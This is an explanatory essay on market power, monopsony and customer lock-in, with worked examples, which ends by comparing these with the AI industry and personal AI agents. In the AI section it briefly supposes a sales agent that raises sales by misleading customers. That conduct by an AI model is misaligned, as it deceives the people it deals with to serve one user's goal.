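# Concentrated market power as a governance problem, and the comparison with AI

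## What market power is and why it is a problem of governance

Market power is a firm's ability to set prices, wages or other terms without losing all its trade to rivals. A wheat farmer has almost none, because buyers can get the same grain from thousands of other farms and won't pay one farmer noticeably more than the going price. The only hospital in a remote town has a great deal. Most businesses fall between the two. A café can add ten cents to the price of a coffee and keep nearly all its customers, because it is on their way to work. In its *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), the European Commission also counts as market power the ability to profitably keep quality, variety or innovation below the competitive level for a time. By that definition, a search engine can have a lot of market power even if it charges its users nothing.

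A dominant firm is one whose market power is large and lasting. The Commission treats market power as a matter of degree but dominance as a yes-or-no status, because the law has to assign duties to particular firms. In EU law, a share of half the market or more, held over a long period, is nearly always enough to establish dominance. Many of today's dominant firms run platforms, which bring together separate groups, such as buyers and sellers, and set the terms on which they deal with each other. Amazon's marketplace and Apple's App Store are examples. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for a market's sales, whether or not any of them has much market power.

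Governance, broadly, is making and enforcing the rules that people live under. Governments do most of it, but dominant firms do some too. The owner of an app store decides which programs may reach a phone, what cut of each sale it takes, and what happens to a developer who objects. Developers did not elect the owner, and if they have no other way to reach those phones' users, they cannot realistically leave. Market power therefore raises questions about governance as well as prices.

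### Measuring it

The standard measure comes from a paper that the economist Abba Lerner published in 1934, while still a graduate student. It compares a product's price, P, with its marginal cost, MC, which is what it costs to make one more unit:

L = (P − MC) / P

Under perfect competition, rivals undercut each other until price falls to marginal cost, and the Lerner index is zero. A firm that charges 10 for something with a marginal cost of 6 has an index of 4/10, or 0.4.

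What stops it from charging 20? Its customers' readiness to leave, which economists express as the elasticity of demand: the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one per cent. For a firm that has chosen its most profitable price, the index equals one divided by that elasticity (ignoring its minus sign), so

L = (P − MC) / P = 1 / |elasticity of demand|

and an index of 0.4 goes with an elasticity of 2.5. It is easy to check. Say the firm sells 100 units at 10 and earns 4 on each, or 400 before overheads. If it raises the price by one per cent, to 10.10, it sells 97.5 units, earns 4.10 on each and takes in 399.75. If it cuts the price to 9.90 it sells 102.5 units at a margin of 3.90, which is 399.75 again. Neither move pays. Had its customers been twice as ready to leave, with an elasticity of 5, its best price would have been 7.50 and its index 0.2. Some economists prefer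 the ratio of price to marginal cost, which Hall, in *Using Empirical Marginal Cost to Measure Market Power in the US Economy*, derives from the index as 1/(1 − L); in the first example it comes to about 1.67.

A positive index can have innocent explanations. Elzinga and Mills (2011), in *The Lerner Index of Monopoly Power*, consider fixed costs the most important. These are costs a firm has to meet however little it sells. One more copy of a computer program costs almost nothing to make, so even a software company that barely recovers its programmers' salaries will have an index close to 1. It would go bankrupt if it priced at marginal cost. In *United States v. Eastman Kodak* (1995), the government's economist estimated the elasticity of demand for Kodak's film at 2, which implies an index of 0.5 and a price twice the marginal cost. The court accepted that such a gap could exist but declined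 to infer market power from it, because Kodak had enormous expenses that short-run marginal cost left out.

The index can also understate market power. It leaves out a firm's power over its workers and suppliers. A monopolist that has become inefficient will look less powerful than it is, because its higher marginal cost narrows the gap between price and cost. The index can't be calculated where users pay nothing, as on most social networks, because the formula divides by price. Researchers have proposed other measures for such firms, including performative power, which measures how much a firm can change a population's behaviour by changing its algorithm.

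Concentration appeals to regulators largely because it is easier to measure than market power. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squares of firms' market shares in per cent. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A single firm gives 10,000, and a hundred equal ones give 100. Squaring gives big firms more weight, so the largest of the four firms contributes over half of the index with 40 per cent of the sales. When two firms merge, the HHI rises by twice the product of their shares, so a merger of the two smallest firms here would add 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points. The US Department of Justice, in *Guideline 1* of its merger guidelines, calls a market above 1,800 highly concentrated and a rise of more than 100 points significant. If a merger meets both conditions, the government presumes that it harms competition, and the firms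 may try to prove otherwise. Even a market of five equal firms is above the 1,800 threshold, with an HHI of 2,000.

### Why a high share does not prove power

Both the HHI and a plain market share record how sales divide between firms today. Market power depends on what would happen if one of those firms raised its price. In 1981 the legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner tied the two together with a version of Lerner's formula for a market with one large firm and many small ones, which Elzinga and Mills reproduce:

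L = s / (E + F × (1 − s))

Here s is the large firm's share, E is the elasticity of demand for the whole market, and F is the percentage by which the small rivals raise output when the price goes up by one per cent. Suppose a firm has 80 per cent of the sales in a market where E is 1. If its rivals cannot expand at all, its index is 0.8, and with a marginal cost of 6 it would charge 30. If its rivals have idle factories and can raise output by 15 per cent for every one per cent increase in price, the index drops to 0.8 / (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 0.2, and the firm would charge 7.50 with the same 80 per cent share. The formula assumes that everyone makes the same product and that the small firms accept the going price, so it fits few real markets closely, but rivals' ability to expand limits a large firm's power over price even where those assumptions fail. Newcomers can limit it in the same way, which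 is why competition authorities put so much effort into examining barriers to entry such as patents, scale and exclusive access to data.

A firm's market share also depends on how the market is defined. A cola maker can have most of the sales of cola but a small share of the sales of all drinks. The usual test is whether customers would switch to another product if the price rose slightly. The European Commission warns that this test can mislead, a problem known as the "cellophane fallacy". If a firm has already raised its price as high as it can, its customers are close to settling for poor substitutes, so the firm appears to have many competitors and can have market power despite a low measured share.

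In young markets with short product cycles, a large market share may vanish within a couple of years, although the Commission adds that a share that stays high even there is still good evidence of dominance. Conversely, a firm with no sales can count as an important competitive force under the EU's draft merger guidelines, for instance if its research threatens the leader, as the law firm Houthoff explains in *Unpacking the EU's Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*. For AI and similar markets, Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, proposes a dashboard rather than a single number, with separate indices for market power, entry and growth, innovation, changes in the firms' ranking, switching, and access to key inputs. The weights on these would vary with the technology and over time. That seems to describe the problem correctly, but it leaves a regulator with a good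 deal of discretion over the answer.

### Three views of why it matters

Even when measurements clearly show that a firm has market power, people disagree about whether this is a problem and, if so, why.

The Chicago school, a group of economists and lawyers who reshaped American competition law from the 1970s on, sees the harm of market power as harm to consumers, which shows up in prices and output. The firm in the earlier example sells 100 units at a price of 10. If its demand curve is a straight line, it would sell 200 at a price of 6, which is what each unit costs to make. Its profit of 400 is a transfer from customers to the firm. The other 100 units go unsold, although people valued them at more than they cost to make, and that loss, worth 200 in all, benefits no one. Elzinga and Mills credit Lerner with turning economists' attention from the profit to this waste. In *The Antitrust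 Paradox* (1978), the legal scholar Robert Bork argued that competition law should have consumer welfare as its only goal, and the US Supreme Court took up the phrase a year later. Bork used the term oddly, because he included the welfare of shareholders, which makes the 200 a harm and the 400 only a transfer. Most people who invoke the standard today would count both as harms. The standard is attractive because it gives courts a question that evidence can answer and protects firms that grew large because their products were better. Chicago scholars also expected high profits to attract new rivals, and thought that a mistaken judgment against an efficient firm could do damage for longer than a monopoly would.

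An older tradition objects to the power itself. Louis Brandeis, who joined the Supreme Court in 1916, thought that private concentrations of economic power were incompatible with self-government, whatever their effect on prices. Two legal scholars later revived the idea. In a 2017 article on Amazon, Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, argued that a standard based on short-run prices could not capture the power of a company that sold cheaply while its rivals came to depend on its warehouses and marketplace. Tim Wu's *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) linked economic concentration to political danger. The tradition's central complaint is that executives are unaccountable, because a few of them make decisions that govern other people's livelihoods, and those people can neither vote them out nor go elsewhere. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*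 applies the argument to AI. It shares the usual worries about prices, but is also concerned that a handful of companies will gain outsized influence over politics and what the public reads.

Critics reply that judges cannot predictably weigh democracy, small business and low prices against one another, and that breaking up an efficient firm with low prices hurts its poorest customers most. This argument is strong against asking judges to balance these goals case by case, but weaker against fixed rules for firms that others cannot avoid, such as the duty to serve everyone on equal terms that railways and telephone companies operated under for generations.

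The third view is that some market power is the price of progress. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that the competition which counts comes from new products and methods that destroy old firms, and that the hope of a temporary monopoly is what pays for them. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt turned this into a mathematical model in 1992. In a simplified form, an innovation that earns a profit of π a year is worth

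V = π / (r + λ)

where r is the interest rate and λ is the yearly chance that somebody else's innovation replaces it. With a profit of 100 million, interest at 5 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of replacement, the prize is 400 million. If the chance of replacement is only 5 per cent, it is a billion. A safer monopoly is thus a bigger incentive to win one. But in the model it is outsiders who do the research, because the current leader would partly be replacing its own profits, and a leader that can block its successors brings the whole process to a halt. Later work by Aghion, Howitt and colleagues on British industries found the most innovation at middling levels of competition, with less at either extreme.

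Much therefore depends on whether market power lasts. A firm that takes 90 per cent of a market and loses it five years later to something better fits Schumpeter's theory of creative destruction. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, cite an estimate that half of the American companies listed in any given year disappear within about ten and a half years, and a count of 209 platforms that failed over two decades. These figures suggest that creative destruction is working. Yet Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have each dominated several markets for far longer, and Stucke and Ezrachi argue that these five can also decide which innovations reach the public, favouring those that support their own businesses over those that threaten them. If they are right, the innovation view is no reason to worry less about these firms, and its supporters have their own reasons to want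 markets kept open to new competitors.

### AI and the three comparisons

The comparison with AI uses three terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, where "general" means that the same system can write, program, analyse images and do much else. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying things or sending email, rather than only answering questions. Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its makers, its users or society want. For example, an agent told to raise a shop's sales might do it by misleading customers. If the shop's owner is content with that, the agent is aligned with its user but misaligned with everyone else.

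Market power is relevant to AI in three ways. First, the AI industry is itself a concentrated market, in which a few firms supply the chips, cloud computing and frontier models that others build on. Second, the corporation may be a working model of a misaligned AI, because it sometimes pursues profit at the expense of the people it was meant to serve. Third, an AI system that acts in the world may reshape its environment, including the people in it, as a dominant firm reshapes its market.

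## Power over workers and suppliers: monopsony

Monopsony is market power over the people a firm buys from, such as workers and suppliers, rather than over its customers. The Cambridge economist Joan Robinson introduced the word in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933). It comes from the Greek for a single buyer, and the classic example is a mining town where the mine is the only place to work. Economists now use the word more broadly. *Monopsony Makes it Big*, a survey by Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), adopts a definition under which an employer has monopsony power if it could cut pay a little without losing its whole workforce. Almost every employer meets that definition, so it is more useful to ask how much monopsony power each one has.

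### Robinson's model

Suppose the mine is the only employer in town and each worker adds 40 dollars an hour to its revenue. People differ in what else they could do with their time, such as farming or looking after children, so the mine has to offer more to attract more of them. Say that the hourly wage it needs to fill L jobs is

w = 10 + L

If many mines competed for these workers, any mine that paid less than 40 would lose its staff to one that paid slightly more and still made a profit. The wage would rise to 40, and 30 people would take jobs.

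The lone mine has no such rival, and it judges each hire by the effect on its total payroll. With 14 workers it pays 24 dollars each, or 336 an hour. To get a fifteenth it must offer 25, and because everyone earns the same wage, the payroll rises to 375. The fifteenth worker therefore costs 39 dollars, 25 in wages and 14 in raises for the others, which is just under the 40 that the worker brings in. A sixteenth would raise the payroll by 41, to 416, so the mine stops at 15 workers and a wage of 25. The payroll for L workers is 10L + L², so one more worker adds about 10 + 2L, and setting that equal to 40 gives L = 15. A single AI system that did the hiring for many separate mines could make the same calculation.

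The mine employs half as many people as competing mines would and pays each of them $15 an hour less, which gives it a profit of $225 an hour. Another 15 people would have worked for between $25 and $40 an hour, and each would have produced $40 of value an hour. Because the mine doesn't hire them, $112.50 an hour is lost to everyone, the same kind of loss a monopolist causes by selling fewer units.

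Surprisingly, a minimum wage can raise employment in this model. If the law sets a minimum of 30 dollars, the mine can no longer hold pay down by hiring fewer people. The twentieth worker costs 30, the same as the first, so the mine hires all 20 who are willing to come. A minimum of 40 would raise employment to the competitive level of 30 workers, and so would a union that insisted on 40. If either pushed the wage above 40, the mine would close.

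### The markdown formula

Few firms are the only employer in town, but the same reasoning applies to any firm once we know how readily workers join or leave when its wage changes. Let e be the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, which is the percentage by which its workforce grows if it raises its wage by one per cent and other employers keep theirs unchanged. Let MRP, the marginal revenue product, be the revenue that one more worker adds.

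If a firm with L workers raises its wage by one per cent, it pays its existing staff an extra 0.01 × w × L. It also attracts 0.01 × e × L new workers and earns MRP − w on each. At the most profitable wage the gain and the cost are equal, so e × (MRP − w) = w, which rearranges to

w = MRP × e / (1 + e)

With an elasticity of 4, a worker who adds 40 dollars to revenue earns 32, or 80 per cent of it. The markdown is 8 dollars, which is 20 per cent of the worker's product but 25 per cent of the wage. Researchers report markdowns both ways, so their percentages aren't always comparable. In the mining town, the elasticity is 25/15, or about 1.67, at the wage the mine chooses, and the formula again gives a wage of 25 dollars.

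The formula is the Lerner index applied to employers' power over wages, and it has a similar weakness. It assumes that the employer maximises profit and can attract staff only through pay. Caldwell and colleagues distinguish having monopsony power from using it. A minimum wage, a union contract or the fear that underpaid staff will slack off can keep pay above the level the formula gives.

### How readily workers leave

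Caldwell and colleagues collected the main estimate of e from each of 73 studies. The median is 1.9, the mean is 3.0, and the middle half of the estimates runs from 1.2 to 3.7. The formula implies that wages are 66 per cent of what workers add to revenue at the median, and 55 to 79 per cent across the middle half.

Estimates of the elasticity vary enormously. A Mexican government programme randomly varied the salaries it offered to recruits, which produced an estimate of 2.15. When a US law raised nurses' pay at veterans' hospitals but not at other hospitals nearby, nurse employment hardly changed, which implies an elasticity of about 0.1. At one large American warehouse company the elasticity was around 17, which implies a markdown of only 6 per cent of the product. Some of the variation comes from timing, because workers who wouldn't quit within a month of a pay cut may quit within a year.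 In one study that compared the two, the short-run elasticity was only 1 to 2 and the long-run elasticity was 4 to 6, so a short experiment can overstate an employer's power.

Estimates also depend on method. Sokolova and Sorensen (2020), in *Monopsony in Labor Markets*, pooled 1,320 estimates from 53 studies and found that those measuring workers' response to pay directly showed much more employer power than those working backwards from its inverse. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), a synthesis of such meta-analyses, gives a corrected estimate of pay about 12 per cent below the worker's product. It also reports more monopsony power over women, and over nurses and teachers. Labour's share of national income gives another reason to doubt the largest markdowns. Caldwell and colleagues calculate that if e were 3 everywhere, labour would receive between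 47 and 60 per cent of national income. The lower end is well below its actual share, even though automation can also depress that share. The typical markdown seems to be between a tenth and a third of the worker's product, and is probably nearer a tenth in the long run.

### Amazon Mechanical Turk

The most striking low estimate comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a market that looks close to perfectly competitive. "Requesters" post small online tasks, such as labelling an image for a few cents, and workers choose from the list. There are many requesters, and workers can move from one to another with a click.

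Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, measured the elasticity there in two ways. They first collected records of more than 600,000 batches of tasks from 2014 to 2017 and looked at how much faster the better-paid batches filled. Since better-paid tasks may also be longer or duller, they trained machine-learning models to predict both pay and filling time from the task descriptions and other details, then compared only the differences in pay and filling time that the predictions left unexplained. A reward 10 per cent higher shortened the filling time by less than 1 per cent.

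They also reanalysed five experiments in which other researchers, or some of their own team, had randomised pay. In one, 1,800 workers were each offered 3, 4 or 5 cents to judge whether a product review was positive, and nobody could see the other groups' offers. Of the 600 workers in each group, 357 accepted at 3 cents, 351 at 4 and 371 at 5, so raising pay by two-thirds brought in only 4 per cent more workers. In the version published in 2020, Dube and colleagues put the elasticity from both approaches at around 0.1.

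With e = 0.1, the formula gives a wage of 0.1/1.1, or 9 per cent of the worker's product. Dube and colleagues' figure is "less than 20%", because their model adds workers' readiness to start a task to their readiness to continue. Their figure assumes that requesters fully exploit their power, which is doubtful because many requesters are academics and at least one research funder has set a minimum wage for such work. Nobody observed what the answers were worth to the requesters. The formula also assumes that an elasticity estimated from modest changes in pay would hold if pay fell to a small fraction of the product, when many workers might log off.

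According to CEPR, a Washington research centre, the economist Alan Manning has raised other doubts about very low estimates: the studies cover short periods, workers may expect a pay change to be temporary, and employers can recruit by means other than pay. The Mechanical Turk results are strong evidence that a requester can offer less and still find workers, but much weaker evidence of how the value of the work is divided.

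### Why workers stay

Mechanical Turk workers can't sort tasks by hourly pay, and they often can't tell in advance how long a task will take or whether the requester will approve the payment. These are search frictions, the obstacles between a worker and a better job. In a standard model, each worker hears from a random number of other employers, λ on average, and takes the best offer. A firm that pays more than a fraction F of its rivals then wins a share

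exp(−λ × (1 − F))

of the workers it approaches. If workers hear from one other employer on average, even the worst-paying firm in town gets 37 per cent of them. If they hear from five, it gets less than 1 per cent. A city may have hundreds of employers, but they don't help a worker who hears from only one.

Workers also care about things other than pay, such as the commute, the hours and how managers treat them, and many will accept lower pay to keep a job that suits them. Caldwell and colleagues think these differences between jobs are probably the largest source of monopsony power. If so, breaking up large employers would remove only part of that power.

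Some employers create frictions by contract. A non-compete clause forbids employees to join or start a rival business for some time after leaving, which gives them fewer places to go and so lowers e. Such clauses appear even in fast food, where staff know few trade secrets, and in places where courts won't enforce them, though a worker who believes the clause is binding may still stay. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban non-competes for most workers, but federal courts have challenged its authority to do so. When the United Arab Emirates made it easier for migrant workers to change employers at the end of a contract, e rose from 1 to 2.5, which by the formula would raise wages from 50 to 71 per cent of the product.

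### Can concentration reveal monopsony?

Because elasticities are hard to measure, many researchers count employers instead. In *Labor Market Concentration*, Azar, Marinescu and Steinbaum (2022) used advertisements from a large American job board to calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for more than 8,000 local markets, each defined as one occupation in one commuting area. The average was 3,157, roughly the level of a market with three equal-sized employers. In a simple comparison, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of concentration was associated with 5 per cent lower advertised pay.

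Many economists reject this kind of comparison because concentration and wages both result from other factors. They usually cite Berry, Gaynor and Scott Morton's *Do Increasing Markups Matter?* (2019). Equitable Growth's *Employer concentration suppresses wages for several million U.S. workers* gives the example of a town in decline. Productivity falls, businesses shrink, and the town ends up with fewer employers and lower pay even if no employer has gained any power. The comparison can also understate how much concentration lowers wages, when a productive firm pays well and draws staff from its rivals.

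Azar and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using changes in the number of employers hiring for the same occupation elsewhere in the country, which a slump in one town would not cause. This raised the estimated effect to 17 per cent. A national fall in demand for an occupation could still reduce both pay and the number of employers, but they calculated that a negative effect would remain unless the direct influence of such changes in demand explained more than three-quarters of the result.

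Mergers provide better evidence because they can reduce the number of employers without a local slump. In *Mergers and Acquisitions, Local Labor Market Concentration, and Worker Outcomes*, Arnold (2021) found that US mergers that increased local concentration lowered earnings, most of all where concentration was already high. Earnings also fell at other firms in the same market, which cost-cutting by the merged firm's new managers can't easily explain. Elena Prager and Matt Schmitt compared areas with and without hospital mergers between 2000 and 2010. They ranked the mergers by how much they raised concentration, according to NIHCM, an American health-policy foundation. Healthcare Dive reports that four years after mergers that raised concentration greatly, nurses and pharmacy workers earned 6.8 per cent less than they otherwise would have, and other skilled staff 4 per cent less. In Brazil,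 however, earnings at neighbouring firms fell by similar amounts whether or not a merger was likely to raise concentration much.

Germany's 2015 minimum wage gives the theory a harder test. In the mining town, a minimum wage of 30 dollars cuts the markdown from 15 to 10. In *Monopsony, Markdowns, and Minimum Wages*, Faia, Lochner and Schoefer (2026) calculated how much markdowns at German firms should have fallen, and found that measured markdowns moved by at most a quarter of that amount. The measurements may be wrong, or the minimum wage may have left firms short of staff. But much of what economists record as a markdown may also have some other cause, and the result is a good reason not to attribute every gap between what workers produce and what they are paid to monopsony.

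### A platform's fees on its sellers

Suppliers can be in the same position as workers. Suppose buyers on an online marketplace pay 100 for an item, and handling the sale costs the platform nothing. If e is now the elasticity of sellers' supply to that platform, the platform profits most by charging a fee of 100/(1 + e), which leaves the seller with 100 × e/(1 + e). A fee of 30, the percentage Apple has long charged large developers on most digital sales, would correspond to an elasticity of about 2.3. A seller with a dozen other marketplaces available may still be unwilling to leave if its customers look for products on only one.

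Real fees are harder to interpret because they pay for hosting, fraud checks and sometimes delivery, and sellers may pass part of them on to buyers. A platform also needs sellers to attract buyers, so it may keep fees below the level in the formula. It has most reason to favour whichever side would leave more readily. Dube and colleagues suggest that on Mechanical Turk that side may be the requesters, which would give Amazon little incentive to redesign the site in the workers' favour.

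### AI developers as buyers of text, art and expertise

AI developers get work from people in two different ways. They pay for new work, such as when they hire doctors or programmers to write examples and grade a model's answers. Robinson's model fits this fairly well. A surgeon with a full-time job can turn down a poor offer, while someone who depends on online tasks may have to accept it. Developers also use existing text, pictures and code, often without paying the people who made them.

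In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that creators are in a weak position in this second market because they negotiate individually with a few powerful companies. They also argue that because copying information costs almost nothing, competition among sellers pushes its price towards zero and leaves nothing to pay for producing it. Copyright, secrecy and the effort of extracting insights from documents have protected creators to some extent. AI weakens that protection, since a model can extract the facts and methods in a work, which copyright doesn't cover. They expect the gains to go to those with the capital to exploit information, while journalists, researchers and artists produce less or keep more of their work secret. This would eventually hurt AI developers too, by leaving them short of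 new material.

Suppose a developer would pay 10 million dollars for a hundred similar news archives, but any ninety would be just as useful. No single archive is worth anything to the developer, because it can do without any one of them. If all hundred negotiate together, they can ask for a large part of the 10 million. Vincent and colleagues therefore want creators to pool their work in joint ventures, whose trusted representatives would negotiate payment, permitted uses and reporting. They ask governments to confirm that such groups don't break competition law, and ask researchers to develop better estimates of what each contribution adds to a model. They doubt that regulation alone would be enough, because AI companies have political influence. They also doubt that freely available models would help much if only firms with capital can profit from them.

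The comparison with a trade union is weaker than it looks. In the mining town, a union wage of 40 doubles employment, but charging for an existing article can only reduce its use, because another copy costs nothing to make. The benefit has to come from new work that nobody would otherwise have produced, and it is uncertain how much there would be.

A coalition of sellers is also a cartel, as Vincent and colleagues partly concede in a footnote on the danger of a "labor cartel". Fees that a large AI company could easily afford might keep smaller ones out, leaving creators with even fewer buyers. Vincent and colleagues suggest that some material could be free to everyone except the market leaders, but a coalition that did this would give up income from everyone else.

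Creators also need to be able to withhold their work. They can't recall copies that developers already have, and where the law allows training without permission, they can sell little beyond access to new or private material. Each member of a bargaining group would be tempted to make its own deal, as some large publishers have done, and developers could turn to non-members or to text generated by other models. Bargaining seems most promising for material that is current and hard to replace, such as specialist medical records or a news agency's reports, and least promising for general prose, which has the most authors and substitutes.

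## How customers and whole markets become locked in

Customers who can't easily change suppliers pay higher prices for much the same reason that workers who can't easily change jobs accept lower pay. Customers, or a whole market, are locked in when they stay with a product because they would lose too much by leaving, even if a better one exists. Lock-in has two main causes. The first is switching costs, which are what a customer loses in money, time, data or habit by changing supplier. Someone with ten years of accounts in one program faces a switching cost because of their own past choices, even if nobody else uses that program. The second is network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. Someone whose friends all use one messaging app has a reason to stay on it, even though installing another takes a minute.

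### Switching costs

*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) gives everyday examples of switching costs: the bother of moving a bank account, the time it takes to learn new software, and the free trips an airline offers repeat customers.

In *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006), Farrell and Klemperer start with two identical firms and one customer, who buys once in each of two periods. Neither firm can commit itself to a future price. Suppose that each unit costs 10 to supply and that changing firms costs the customer 4. In the second period the rival can't go below 10 without losing money, and the customer would have to bear the 4 on top of that. The firm that made the first sale can therefore charge just under 14 and keep the customer. This makes the first sale worth an extra 4 to whoever wins it, so the firms undercut each other until the first price falls to 6. If c is the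 cost and s the switching cost,

first price = c − s

second price = c + s

The customer pays 20 in total, which is what two units cost to supply and what they would have sold for without a switching cost. A regulator who looked only at the second period would calculate a Lerner index of 4/14, or 0.29, and conclude that the seller had market power. Over both periods the index is zero. This holds even if the customer doesn't foresee the higher price, because sellers competing for the first sale discount it by 4.

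Farrell and Klemperer think real markets usually work less well than this. When a printer is cheap and its ink expensive, people buy a better printer than they need and then print too little. A very generous opening offer attracts customers who take it and leave, so a firm may spend its expected profits on advertising instead, which does much less for the customer. Once customers are locked in, the firm can also let quality fall instead of raising the price.

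Many firms have to charge old and new customers the same price. A firm with many captive customers then prefers a high price, which lets smaller rivals win new customers. Because of this "fat-cat" effect, as Klemperer calls it, switching costs on their own tend to shrink large market shares. In most models, switching costs still raise prices and profits overall, although Klemperer saw little convincing evidence from real markets.

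Few researchers have measured switching costs directly. Farrell and Klemperer report estimates of about 4 per cent of the loan for Norwegian bank borrowers and between 0 and 11 per cent of the average balance for Finnish bank accounts. American households that changed breakfast cereal behaved as if switching cost them $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. Trying a new cereal is unlikely to be that much trouble, so some of the figure probably reflects tastes that the data didn't capture. These studies also assume that customers never think ahead, which is a serious gap because the theory is about prices over time.

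### Network effects and Arthur's model

Telephones have a direct network effect, since each new subscriber is another person to call, while operating systems have an indirect one, because more users attract more software. The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro worked out much of the theory in the 1980s. Klemperer draws two lessons from their work. The first is that large firms often prefer their products to be incompatible with rivals', because compatibility would give a small rival's customers the benefit of the large network. The second is that expectations can keep a leader in place. If everyone believes that a firm such as Microsoft could win the market back whenever it liked, they keep choosing it, and it may never need to make the best product.

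In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur offered a simple model of how one product first gets ahead. The model became famous when he published a later version as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and each chooses permanently between technologies A and B. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value for those who come later.

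The first arrivals simply choose their favourite. Suppose that A then gets three ahead, with 8 users to B's 5. The next person who prefers B compares 8 + 8 = 16 for A with 10 + 5 = 15 for B, and chooses A. That takes the lead to four, which makes A even more attractive to the next arrival, and from then on everyone chooses A. People who prefer B give it up when

A's lead > (10 − 8) / 1 = 2

Until one side is three ahead, each new arrival is equally likely to move the lead by one in either direction. One side is certain to get three ahead eventually. With these numbers that takes nine arrivals on average, if people who are indifferent at a lead of two stick with their favourite. The order in which a few people arrive therefore decides the market permanently, and even perfect knowledge of everyone's tastes would not have helped anyone predict the winner.

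Lock-in also gets harder to undo over time. When A is three ahead, a subsidy of just over 1 will get someone who prefers B to choose it, but when A is a hundred ahead, the subsidy has to be more than 98.

So far the market could not lock in to a worse technology, because A and B were equally good overall. It can if the two improve at different rates. Suppose everyone agrees that A is worth 10 at the start and B only 8, but each person who adopts A adds 1 to its value, while each person who adopts B would add 2 to its value. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after that, because A is worth more than B each time someone chooses. The hundredth adopter gets a technology worth 109, when B would have been worth 206 if the previous 99 people had chosen it.

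This result depends on some strong assumptions. One is that the benefits of adoption never run out. If earlier adopters could add no more than 2 in total in the first example, nobody would ever have a reason to abandon their favourite, and both technologies would survive. Another is that nobody owns the technologies. An owner of B who knew how good it would become could win the whole market by giving the first buyer a discount of a little over 2 and the second a token discount. Klemperer notes that firms often price low to win early customers, but that products whose advantages appear late usually still struggle.

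### The QWERTY dispute

Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, whose letters Christopher Sholes arranged in 1873 so that his typewriter's type bars would jam less often. Employers bought the machines, typists learned the layout, and other manufacturers copied it. In the 1930s August Dvorak designed a rival layout that, according to Arthur, was reportedly 35 per cent faster. The economic historian Paul David made the story famous in a 1985 article. He cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days.

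In "The Fable of the Keys" (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the evidence. They found signs that Dvorak, a naval officer at the time, had been involved in the Navy's experiments. They also described a 1956 government test in which typists who switched to the new keyboard needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. With further training, those typists improved more slowly than a group who practised on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that QWERTY had survived because it was about as good as the alternatives.

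Klemperer thinks the market was a poor test of QWERTY even if David's critics are right about typing speeds, because in the 1870s there was a real chance that somebody would later invent a better keyboard, and nothing could have persuaded typists to wait for it. This is a good argument, but it shows only that a market can settle too early, whereas David claimed that this one had settled on the wrong keyboard. Today almost anyone can switch a computer to Dvorak in a settings menu, but very few people do. Either the gain is small or relearning to type is a large switching cost, and neither explanation needs a network effect.

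Other leaders have lost markets that looked locked in. WordPerfect was the leading word processor on personal computers in the late 1980s, and its users had memorised its commands. When they moved from DOS to Windows, they had to learn a new program anyway, and many chose Microsoft Word. MySpace was the largest American social network until Facebook overtook it in 2009, partly because people could join Facebook without leaving MySpace. Internet Explorer had over 90 per cent of the browser market in the early 2000s and lost its lead to Google's Chrome about ten years later. All browsers open more or less the same pages, so trying a new one takes little effort. Lock-in seems weakest when a new generation of technology forces everyone to choose again, or when people can use two products side by side. Two of the three winners, though, Microsoft and Google, already dominated another market.

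### Personal AI agents

Personal AI agents may be the next such generation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released consumer versions since mid-2026 (Colville, *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, 2026). Meta launched Muse on 8 September with a free tier, and OpenAI followed three weeks later with Dots, at first for customers on plans costing $100 a month or more, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse vs ChatGPT Dots* (2026). Both run on their own cloud computers and keep working after the user closes the app. The data firm Sensor Tower estimated that Muse had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, according to Gadget Flow's *OpenAI Dots vs. Meta Muse*.

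People can switch between chatbots fairly easily, since a question typed into one works just as well in another. Von Thun argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that agents will be much harder to leave. One reason is that a new agent would have to learn what the old one had stored about the user and their work. Muse keeps details about its user from earlier tasks, and Dots keep track of continuing projects, as Shivam explains in *Chatbots to always-on AI*.

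Connected accounts and permissions add to the work of switching agents. Dots can connect to more than 4,000 applications, and anyone who leaves has to link a new agent to each one they use. Muse's users also decide what it may read, what it may change and which actions need their approval. These decisions take some care. Gadget Flow describes a man selling equipment online who tapped "Allow Always" instead of "Allow One Time", after which Muse gave a buyer his home address. Users who have got these settings right have a good reason not to switch and set permissions again.

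Agents also differ in where they can shop. Amazon blocks Muse, while Meta has made deals with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy to let Muse shop there, according to The Journal's *Could an AI agent work for you*. If a rival agent can't use a shop, the user can't change that.

An AI agent offered free with its own cloud computer looks like the low-price first period of Farrell and Klemperer's model. Offering it free would also make sense for a company that expected its costs to fall, so the free tier is weak evidence of a plan to raise prices later. Any later increase might not appear on the user's bill. Colville expects a dominant agent to charge merchants high commissions and to favour advertisers in its answers.

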